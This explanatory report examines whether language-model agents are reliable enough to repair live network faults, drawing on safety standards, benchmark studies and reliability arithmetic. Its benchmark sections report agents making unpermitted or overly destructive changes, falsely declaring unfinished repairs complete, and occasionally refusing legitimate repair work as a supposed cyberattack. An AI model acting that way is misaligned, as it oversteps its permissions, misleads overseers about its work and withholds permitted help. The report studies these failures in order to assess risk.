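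Marszal's example is an industrial heater with liquid flowing through tubes in its firebox. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The safety system would put out the fire, but restarting the heater is slow and expensive, so many companies first have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum. This makes the plant safer, and they may claim that it reduces the risk by a factor of 10. But if a fault in the control system caused the flow to drop, they probably shouldn't claim any reduction, because the same fault may stop the control system from responding.

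IEC 61511 doesn't cover phone networks, but its reasoning applies to them too. An operator that treated a language model as ordinary control software could claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk, even if the model was right 95 or 99.9 percent of the time in tests. The operator also couldn't count the model as protection against faults the model had caused.

The limit would also change the calculation for the nationwide outage. If the check that blocks bad changes is ordinary software, the operator can claim a factor of only 10 for it, not the 50 needed. The agent would then have to make a fifth as many dangerous mistakes. If one mistake in 100 is still dangerous, the agent would need to be 99 percent accurate instead of 95.

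IEC 61511 also bars engineers from assuming that an ordinary control loop fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. Kenexis calls this the rule that people complain about most, and Marszal agrees that it is pessimistic. If loops really failed that often, a small plant with 100 of them would have about ten dangerous failures a year. He still defends the rule, partly because companies often let staff change ordinary control loops without a formal review, which allows human errors. A company may claim a lower rate only if it builds and runs the loop as a SIL 1 safety system.

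A system that falls below SIL 1 still needs controls. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* tells inspectors to expect competent staff, a clear specification, periodic testing and controlled access to the software, even where the system reduces risk by a factor of ten or less.

### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known target. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, puts the limit for European airliners at an average of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for each failure condition. Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. In the United States, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) also relates the probability of a failure to its severity, but as guidance that manufacturers are not legally required to follow.

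Unlike the 95 percent in the telecom documents, this number has a published derivation. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it starts from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one may cause at most one accident in a billion hours. The 100 is a round guess, but anyone can redo the calculation with a different number. With 1,000 such conditions, the limit for each would be one accident in 10 billion hours.

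For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a year, a limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours would allow one catastrophic mistake in about 114 million actions. The limit covers only catastrophic mistakes, so an agent could be wrong about one fan in 20 and still meet it, if none of those errors could cause a catastrophe.

Besides setting a numerical limit, aircraft certification requires designers to assume that any single component may fail during any flight, however unlikely that is. A network operator could do the same by assuming that the agent will at some point take the worst action its permissions allow, and asking whether the network would survive.

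### Harm that an average hides

Error budgets and expected costs both average harm over all actions, which can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose a right action gains 1 and a mistake usually costs 1, but one mistake in 1,000 costs a million. The average mistake then costs about 1,001, and the break-even accuracy is 99.9 percent. If the agent got 5 percent of its actions wrong, an operator that reviewed 200 actions would probably find about ten mistakes, none of which cost a million. It would estimate the cost of a mistake at 1 and conclude that 50 percent accuracy was enough.

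Some harm is also impossible to undo. Google compares two faults in a contacts application: profile pictures sometimes fail to load, or users can see each other's private contacts. Both might produce the same number of errors, but Google would temporarily take the whole service down to stop the second, because a leak of private data can't be reversed. An agent that deletes the only copy of a subscriber database, or cuts off a call for an ambulance, does damage of this kind.

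One response is to put a very large number for C into the formula, but the threshold then depends almost entirely on a made-up figure. If C has no limit, the required accuracy is 100 percent, which no agent can reach. Rabanser and colleagues deal with this by leaving safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would look good on average, so they treat any loss of safety as a violation of a hard constraint. The simplest constraint for an operator is to prevent the agent from taking irreversible actions. The operator then needs to calculate an accuracy threshold only for the remaining actions.

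### Who decides what is tolerable

The limit on harm can't be calculated, and the three methods leave it to different people to set. In the error-budget approach, O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* says "the business or the product must establish" the target. This works when the business bears most of the loss, but less well for a phone network, because an operator that measures harm by its own lost revenue leaves out the subscriber who couldn't reach an ambulance. KDDI's outage, for example, hindered emergency calls, and very little of the resulting harm would appear in the company's accounts.

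Littlewood writes that the limit for critical systems is ultimately what society regards as an acceptable risk, which regulators usually judge on its behalf. According to Kenexis, some countries set numerical limits on accidents that kill people outside a plant, while the United States leaves the judgment to the companies that run the plants.

Meeting a regulator's limit may not be enough. English law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), as Ladkin (2008) explains. They have to keep adding protection until its cost becomes disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Google, by contrast, treats its availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because reliability beyond the target takes money and time away from new features. In the example with $900 of extra revenue, Google would spend up to $900 and stop. If lives were at stake, ALARP could require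 a company to spend more than the calculated benefit. An operator whose agent was already within its error budget would still have to add any cheap check that prevented serious harm.

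## How reliable are language models at operations work?

In the most realistic tests published in 2026, no language model agent came close to repairing 95 percent of the faults it faced. The best agent repaired about 2 percent in a test where some 60 faults arrived within an hour, and 79 percent in a test where most problems involved a single fault. In these tests, researchers run a copy of a working application, break it on purpose, and give the agent tools to find and fix the damage. The results differ widely because the researchers chose different faults, models and definitions of a successful repair.

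### Finding the cause

*ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) found that agents resolved only 11.4 percent of its site reliability scenarios. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, later worked with IBM on a version that covers only diagnosis. The agent receives a saved snapshot of a failing system and must name the components that contributed to the failure. When Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) appeared in May, the leading models scored below 50 percent. By late November, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* leaderboard with 56.2 percent. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra ranks below the top three, so a newer model isn't always better at diagnosis.

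*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in a live system, because a snapshot can't show whether a diagnosis leads to a repair. The agent submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the fault. A second language model, which agreed with a human expert on 95 percent of a sample, grades the diagnosis against a checklist. Software then checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

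Clark and colleagues also ran every problem with "noise" (brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program restarting or a few lost data packets). They tested Stratus, an agent designed for operations, and two general coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex).

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis, without noise | With noise | Successful repair, without noise | With noise |
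| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, by about 10 percentage points for the three stronger ones. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating. Noise affected repair rates less, except for Stratus with Claude Sonnet. Since a live network always has some unrelated problems, the results with noise are the better guide to how agents would perform on one.

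The agents did much worse on unfamiliar faults. Thirteen of the benchmark's 90 problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks didn't cover. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8 percent of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2 percent of the new ones. Codex fell from 57.8 to 15.4 percent. When a disk was returning errors, Stratus and Claude Code diagnosed an application fault in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

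In some of the new problems, as in the KDDI outage, automatic retries keep the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. The agents usually found the settings that caused the retries, but none identified both of the interacting causes that keep the failure going.

### From a right diagnosis to a wrong repair

In SREGym, agents repaired 68 to 89 percent of the faults they diagnosed correctly and 22 to 62 percent of those they misdiagnosed. After a wrong diagnosis, some agents succeeded by recognising the symptom and applying a common remedy, and others by noticing that the failure was still there and trying something else.

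The gap between diagnosis and repair is wider when a model has to commit to one plan. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) collected 302 incidents from a demonstration online shop. For each, a model had to name the faulty service, the type of fault, a repair, and the part of the system to apply it to. The strongest models found the faulty service in 91.4 to 99.7 percent of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3 percent. Even when they correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5 to 62.0 percent of their repairs were invalid.

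Suppose the shopping cart can't look up the network address of another service. A model may correctly diagnose this problem and still propose restarting the shopping cart, which leaves the lookup broken.

Part of this gap probably comes from the grading. Qi and colleagues gave the true service and fault type to a simple fixed rule, and it chose a valid repair only 59.9 percent of the time, about as often as the best model. A less crude method could do better, but the score suggests that choosing a valid repair requires details that a correct diagnosis doesn't contain, such as which traffic rule to roll back. The researchers also tested the plans of one model, Qwen, on the live system, and all 146 valid plans restored the service, so the grading doesn't seem too generous. It may be too strict, since a plan that wasn't on the approved list got no credit even if it would have worked.

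### Repairs that hold

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) uses the strongest models and the strictest definition of success of any of these repair tests. Its 20 tasks cover three applications: an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. The agent has an hour, limited permissions and read-only access to the monitoring data, and simulated customers keep using the application while it works.

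A run must pass both an outcome gate and a safety gate. For the outcome gate, the application runs for three minutes under fresh traffic after the agent has finished. Its speed, error rate and share of requests completed must all be within the range researchers measured on a healthy copy. For the safety gate, software restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent made only permitted changes and that protected data is intact. For example, an agent might silence an alarm by emptying an overloaded queue, and the safety gate is meant to catch the loss of the queued jobs.

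Fu and colleagues ran ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, three times per task, for 3,000 runs in all. About 38 percent of the runs passed. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64.3 percent at its best setting according to the abstract, though other parts of the paper give 60 and 65 percent. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59 percent, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 54 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 with 44 percent. Because there are only 20 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval around Astra's 59 percent is wide, from 43 to 74 percent.

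The older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had pass rates of 37 and 36 percent, so the rate rose about 20 points in one generation. The study doesn't include the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, which may well score higher, but they would need another large gain to reach 95 percent.

Two thirds of the failed runs passed one of the gates, so a test with a single check could have produced a much higher score. Fu and colleagues also sorted the roughly 1,900 failed runs by what went wrong. A run can appear in more than one row.

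| What went wrong | Failed runs |
| --- | --- |
| The fault, or damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair didn't survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent finished while the service was still unhealthy | 756 |
| The agent changed something it wasn't permitted to change | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

In 55 percent of the runs with usable records, the agent made every change in the researchers' solution, but 41 percent of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too early, for example before a backlog had cleared or before it had removed duplicate records that the fault had created. In most of the others, the agent failed a safety check, often because it changed a setting again after fixing the problem.

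Agents were also poor judges of whether they had finished. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs and declared the job complete in 549 of them. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues had a hidden process restore the fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs, each time because a quick test happened to pass before the fault returned. An operator that lets an agent close its own tickets would record all of these false reports as repairs.

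Raising Astra's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its pass rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 percent, while more than doubling the cost of a run. The model was also inconsistent, with only a 41 percent chance of passing the same task three times in a row.

### Human administrators on the same faults

Only one of these studies compares agents with engineers on the same work. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 106 problems in live databases running PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. A repair counted as safe if it restored the database without breaking any safety constraint. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9 percent.

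Over 848 runs, the eight automated systems diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7 percent, repaired it in 19.6 percent, and repaired it safely in 12.4 percent. So more than a third of the working repairs were unsafe. The safe repair rate was 19.6 percent on easy scenarios and 7.6 percent on hard ones.

If every failed run counts as a wrong action, an agent that succeeds in 17.9 percent of runs does more good than harm only when a right action helps at least 4.6 times as much as a wrong one hurts. That might be true when the agent restarts a crashed program, but it seems very unlikely when the agent works on a production database, where a mistake can destroy data.

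The systems included two database agents built on GPT-5.5, which is older than the best models in Incident-Arena. The gap has therefore probably narrowed since July, but it is unlikely to have closed. In November, *DiagDBench* (2026), a test with 454 expert-annotated database problems, still reported "persistent performance limitations" across several agents.

### Sixty faults in an hour

In most tests, the agent handles one incident at a time and knows that something is wrong. An engineer on duty during a large outage may face dozens of alarms from several faults and has to work out which belong together. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation with about 60 faults that hit an application over an hour, around six of them active at any moment, followed by half an hour without new ones. The agent starts work every two minutes, reads the accumulated alerts,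 and has less than two minutes to act. Each fault disappears by itself after 4 to 12 minutes, and only repairs made before then count.

An agent earns a third of the credit for a fault by linking it to the right alerts, another third by also finding the cause, and the last third by also repairing it. Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3 out of 100. It groups most alerts with ordinary rules and calls a language model once per round to diagnose them and plan repairs. A script with no language model scored 33.5, higher than every other combination of agent and model.

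Nearly all of these points came from grouping alerts and finding causes. The script repaired 2.4 percent of the faults, more than any other method. Agents usually acted on the right service but applied a remedy that didn't work, or found the right remedy too late. In one run, Claude Code tried two useless configuration changes and a third change that the system rejected. It then correctly rolled the service back, but the rollback didn't take effect before the fault was due to end two minutes later.

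In 7 of the 19 combinations that Tian and colleagues tested, including the script, more customer requests failed or were slow with the agent than in a run where nobody did anything. In the worst case, there were 50 percent more such requests. The comparison uses only one run without an agent for each application, so small differences may be due to chance, but a difference of 50 percent probably isn't.

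These results say little about the best models. Tian and colleagues used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna because they are cheap, and they note that neither is the most capable model available. The schedule is also much harsher than a normal hour at work. With fewer faults, and with each fault left in place until the end of the run, one of the agents did far better using the same model:

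| Faults per run | Linked to the right alerts | Repaired | All three stages completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 72.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The short runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent that can handle single faults on ordinary days can also handle a major outage, when it would be most useful and its mistakes would do the most damage.

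### Acting on the wrong thing

An agent can also carry out a task correctly but on the wrong object. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They wrote the instruction for each job in 32 versions. Some versions name the exact object, while others refer to "the old one" when several objects would fit. The versions also differ in how clearly they state the action and in whether they place the job on a shared or production system. The correct action for a job is the same in every version.

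Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and coding agent, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, without requiring anyone to confirm the agents' actions. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agents acted, they went beyond what the user intended, either by changing the wrong object or by doing something broader or more destructive than necessary. Vague references to the intended object were the main reason agents changed the wrong one. Telling an agent that the system was shared or in production barely made it less likely to act.

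Only one of the 32 versions is completely explicit, so these percentages are much higher than an operator would see with carefully written instructions. But an agent that responds to alarms often has no written instructions. An alarm may report that calls are failing without naming the router responsible, so the agent has to choose the target. In Incident-Arena, too, most of the runs with a forbidden change were ones where the agent changed a different subsystem from the one with the fault.

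### Telecom and power networks

Almost all of this evidence comes from cloud software. For telecoms, the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, published benchmarks in 2025 that included turning an operator's intentions into network configurations, such as the settings that give emergency calls priority in one region. The top models scored under 30 out of 100 on this task. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the current figure is probably higher, but the 2026 study of network configuration repair showed that configuration is still a weak point.

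Tests on live telecom equipment are even rarer. Fu and colleagues mention one, OperAID, which has three tasks and checks repairs on a live 5G core network. The better-known τ²-Bench Telecom simulates technical support for phone customers, so a high score on it isn't evidence that a model can run the network.

There is even less evidence for power grids. None of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, including their own, involves a grid. A grid operator would have to extrapolate from results on online shops and databases, where engineers can usually roll back a bad change. On a grid, opening the wrong circuit breaker cuts off customers immediately and can overload other lines, and closing it again may not undo the damage.

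### What the tests leave out

Some features of the tests make the models look better than they would in production. Incident-Arena, like the developers' own tests of troubleshooting agents, includes only real faults, so its scores don't account for false alarms. Of the 13 benchmarks, only ORCA-bench fully tests cases in which the right answer is to change nothing, and it covers only diagnosis. The weakest model it tested invented an implausible cause in 40 percent of its reports.

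The tests also make evidence easier to get than it can be in practice. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent that helped a company's application developers. A private network, an identity check and a read-only gateway that a person had to operate stood between the agent and the database. The decisive evidence was the records showing which transactions were blocking each other, but the agent couldn't see them, and a more capable model couldn't have either.

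Test systems can be much smaller than live ones. The largest application in Incident-Arena runs as 47 groups of containers, whereas China Telecom's Jiangsu branch monitors more than 100,000 network nodes. Most of the scores also don't separate failures by severity, so an operator can't use them to estimate how much harm a wrong action would do.

Other features make the models look worse. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that exposed weaknesses in the leading models. They also gave the agents as little information as possible, whereas an operator could supply repair manuals and records of past faults. The agents in Incident-Arena had no clock, and running out of time or steps caused between a quarter and a third of the two GPT-6 models' failures. In a few cases a model refused a task because its safeguards misclassified the repair as a cyberattack, and the researchers counted that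 as a failure after three retries.

Whether the benchmark scores are too low or too high therefore depends on the job. Operators that let software act alone usually begin with a short list of familiar faults and simple remedies, such as resetting a base station after a specified alarm. The scores are probably too low for that work, because the researchers left out most of the easy cases. They are probably too high for a rare fault that spreads through a national network, because the agents did worst on unfamiliar failures and on many faults at once, and a national outage is likely to involve both.

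## Why is average accuracy not enough?

Suppose an operator tests two agents on 1,000 faults and both are 95 percent accurate. The steady agent fails on the same 50 faults every time the operator repeats the test. The erratic agent has a 5 percent chance of failing on each fault, so it fails on a different 50 or so each time. If the operator runs every fault five times, the steady agent succeeds all five times on 95 percent of the faults, but the erratic agent does so on only about 77 percent (0.95⁵).

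The steady agent is easier to manage. Once engineers know which faults it mishandles, they can stop it from acting on those and let it handle the rest. They can't do this with the erratic agent, because it might fail on any fault.

The operator can't tell from total scores which kind of agent it has. Over five rounds of 1,000 faults, the erratic agent's best and worst scores would typically differ by only about 1.6 percentage points. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave models the same exam questions five times and found differences of 0.2 to 1.6 points. It warns that a stable score doesn't show that a model is correct, since the model may repeat its mistakes. A stable total also doesn't show that the mistakes are the same ones each time, so the operator has to compare the results fault by fault to find out.

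### Success once and success every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Researchers calculate both for each task and then average over the tasks. With one attempt, both equal ordinary accuracy. With more attempts, pass@k tends to rise and pass^k tends to fall.

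| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| pass@5 | 95% | 99.99997% |
| pass^5 | 95% | 77.4% |

Pass@5 makes the erratic agent look almost perfect. It is reasonable for judging a programming assistant if someone can test five drafts and keep one that works. On a live network the first attempt takes effect, so pass^k is the better guide.

Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs by calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in five runs out of six, five of the 15 possible groups of four leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is one third. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, adds that the estimate predicts new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays the same. An agent that succeeds in every run may behave differently after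 a model update.

Real agents with equal averages can differ as much as the two imaginary ones. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each succeeded in 29 percent of single attempts at auditing tasks. But GLM-5.2 succeeded in all eight attempts on 16 percent of the tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on almost none.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and granting access to software, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B had an average success rate of 52 percent. It succeeded at least once on 89 percent of the tasks, but all 20 times on only 11 percent. Claude Opus 5 averaged 67 percent and succeeded all 20 times on 48 percent of the tasks, so it was much more consistent.

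Newer models show the same problem on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 simple problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, each in four slightly different versions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 18 models, answered 97.8 percent correctly on a single try, but it had only a 92.4 percent chance of answering all four versions of a problem correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

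If Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have scored only about 70 percent on the stricter measure, so most of its errors must be concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Real models therefore seem to behave partly like the steady agent and partly like the erratic one.

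Even consistent failures may be hard to exclude in advance. On most problems that one of the better models ever got wrong, it failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. If the same is true of network faults, an operator couldn't just exclude "routing faults", because the agent might handle nearly all of them and fail on one unusual configuration. But Kelly and colleagues' questions involve no tools, and most of the errors came from misreading images, so the percentages don't apply to operations work.

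### Twenty steps in a row

Repairing a fault takes several steps, and the chance of an error grows with each one. If each step is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, an agent gets 20 steps in a row right only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). To get all 20 right 95 percent of the time, it needs to be 99.74 percent accurate on each step (the twentieth root of 0.95), which is about one error in 390 steps instead of one in 20.

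| Steps | Overall success at 95% per step | Overall success at 99% per step | Accuracy per step needed for 95% overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77.4% | 95.1% | 98.98% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% | 99.49% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 81.8% | 99.74% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 60.5% | 99.90% |

These figures apply only if one wrong step ruins the repair, and often it doesn't. An agent that opens the wrong log can open the right one next. If the agent notices and corrects 80 percent of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises from 95 to 99 percent, and the agent completes 82 percent of 20-step repairs. To complete 95 percent, it would have to correct about 19 out of 20 mistakes.

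There is some evidence that agents are bad at recovering when a step fails. Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their main problem. On average, the main problem in 80 percent of them was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97 percent.

Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately caused tool failures and found that most models coped well, probably because many of those failures, such as timeouts, go away when the agent tries again. But a lookup that fails because the agent has the wrong record number will keep failing until the agent finds its mistake. Some mistakes also do harm before anyone can correct them. An agent that restarts the wrong router cuts off calls even if it notices the mistake immediately.

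Errors are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that misdiagnoses a fault at step 3 of a 20-step repair will probably choose wrong actions in the remaining steps. With 95 percent accuracy per step, an agent could complete anywhere from none to 95 percent of its repairs, depending on how its errors are distributed. It completes 95 percent if every failed repair is wrong at all 20 steps, and none if every repair contains exactly one error.

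Accuracy per step is therefore a poor predictor of how many repairs will succeed, so an operator has to test whole repairs. Most agents probably complete more than the 36 percent of repairs they would if their errors were independent, because the errors come in clusters. But this clustering also means that a failed repair contains many wrong actions instead of one.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured reliability separately from accuracy for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data (such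 as 14:00 to 2:00 PM), and made tools fail with 20 percent probability.

Their measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.81. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

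In the same study, agents usually chose the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. The order may not matter in a web search, but on a network it matters a great deal whether an agent moves traffic off a router before or after restarting it.

Robustness here means accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.9. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions caused bigger drops for some models, especially on the GAIA benchmark. This sensitivity to wording could be a problem in a network with equipment from several manufacturers, because their alarms may describe the same fault in different words.

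To measure severity, a language model read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as a booking change that the customer hadn't asked for. The worst violation in each task counted as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how serious it was. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

An agent can get a high safety score despite many violations. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agent ranked second for overall reliability has a safety score of 0.97, yet it broke a rule in about 6 percent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

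The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its success). It rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from the scoring. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent fails nearly every time, so it scores 0.80 for consistency in outcomes, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. Weak agents therefore start with a fairly high reliability score, which leaves less room for improvement. Still, the two measures rank the best agents slightly differently. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability, behind an agent with an accuracy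 of 74.6 percent.

The study has other limits. Neither benchmark involves infrastructure, and the researchers used only one software setup for each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random sampling that models normally use to choose their words, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. Consistency figures quoted from an early version of the paper are too low because its formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs disagreed.

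### What better models would solve

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two equally accurate agents can behave very differently, so reliability must be measured separately from accuracy. Some object that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, since an agent that is always right is always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching.

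The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for consistency. If repeated attempts are independent, an agent with 95 percent accuracy has a pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed) between 77 and 95 percent. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the range is only 99.5 to 99.9 percent, so steady and erratic agents barely differ. Recent models are moving in this direction. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, single-try accuracy on Kelly and colleagues' questions rose from 85.7 to 93.4 percent, and the score on the stricter measure rose from 49.7 to 73.7 percent. Perfect consistency would also be an unfair standard, since individual people answered only about 91 percent of the original questions correctly.

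Agents are nowhere near 99.9 percent accurate at repairing live systems. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee that they will work in conditions the test didn't cover, or limit how much harm their remaining mistakes do.

### One mistake at a thousand sites

Engineers often rely on backups failing independently. If two pumps each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. They will fail together more often if they stand in the same basement, because one flood can disable both. When a single cause disables several things at once, it is called a common-cause failure.

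An operator that runs the same language model at every site risks the same mistake at all of them at once. Suppose a faulty update from a manufacturer sets off the same misleading alarm at 1,000 radio sites, and an agent with 95 percent accuracy responds at each of them. If its errors are independent, it takes the wrong action at about 50 sites, and almost never at more than 75. If it responds the same way everywhere, it makes no mistakes in 19 out of 20 such events, but takes the wrong action at all 1,000 sites in the other one.

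The average is 50 failed sites in both cases, but the harm is very different. When 50 scattered sites fail, the cells around them can cover part of the gap, but when all 1,000 fail, no working cells are left to do so.

This reverses the comparison between the steady agent and the erratic one. If the misleading alarm is among the faults that the steady agent gets wrong, it will make the same mistake at every site, while the erratic agent will make it at about one site in 20. Consistency helps engineers learn what an agent can't do, but it makes any weakness they haven't found more dangerous. An operator can reduce the damage by letting the agent act at a few sites first and waiting to see what happens.

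Shared mistakes also weaken the protection from running several agents together. If three agents are each wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same fault once in 8,000 cases, compared with once in 20 if they always make the same mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of such agents.

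Using models from different companies should help, but their errors can also overlap. One of Kelly and colleagues' spatial problems had four versions, and 15 of the 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic failed on the same one. There were 78 failed attempts on that version and only 11 on the other three combined. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so this probably exaggerates how often models share a mistake.

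A change to the agent can also be a common cause. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which proposes a method for specifying and testing business agents, points out that many of the changes that alter an agent's behaviour come from outside the team that runs it. For example, a provider may retire a model version, or another department may change a data format. If every site runs the same agent, such a change can affect them all on the same day.

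### Requiring success in every trial

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production, but they don't say what the scores should be. Song proposes a specific rule for deciding whether to release a new version. Engineers run each test case three to five times, and a case passes only if every trial succeeds. Every case has to pass if it tests a rule about safety, the agent's authority, or when the agent must hold back for lack of evidence. For ordinary quality, a lower share of cases, such as 95 percent, is enough.

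Even the quality requirement is stricter than 95 percent accuracy. With five trials per case, the erratic agent would need to be about 99 percent accurate to meet it.

A mobile operator might have a safety rule that the agent must never restart both routers of a redundant pair at once. If a new version did so in even one of five trials of a single test case, the operator wouldn't release it, however well it performed otherwise. Song reasons that a prohibited action in one trial out of five would still be a breach in production. A test also counts as failed if it can't establish whether the agent broke a safety rule. When an incident reveals a new kind of mistake, engineers add a case for it to the permanent test set.

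Song illustrates the rule with made-up numbers for an agent that reviews customers' product comments before publication. A change to the agent's instructions raises the share of cases it passes from 91.0 to 93.5 percent, mainly because it sends fewer comments to a person unnecessarily. But it now also approves comments containing personal data in 3 of the 20 cases that test for this, so under the rule the team can't release the new version, despite its higher average. Song doesn't measure how many failures the rule prevents in practice.

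Requiring an agent to pass every safety trial without a violation catches frequent violations but often misses rare ones. Suppose an operator runs 20 safety cases five times each, for 100 trials. If the trials are independent, an agent that commits a violation in 5 percent of them on average has less than a 1 percent chance of passing. With a violation rate of 1 percent, its chance of passing is 37 percent. With a rate of one in 1,000, its chance is about 90 percent, but it would still commit about ten violations a year if it faced 10,000 similar situations annually.

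## How much testing shows that a threshold has been met?

A hundred clean trials are too few to rule out rare violations. An operator can calculate how many clean trials it needs for good evidence that the threshold has been met.

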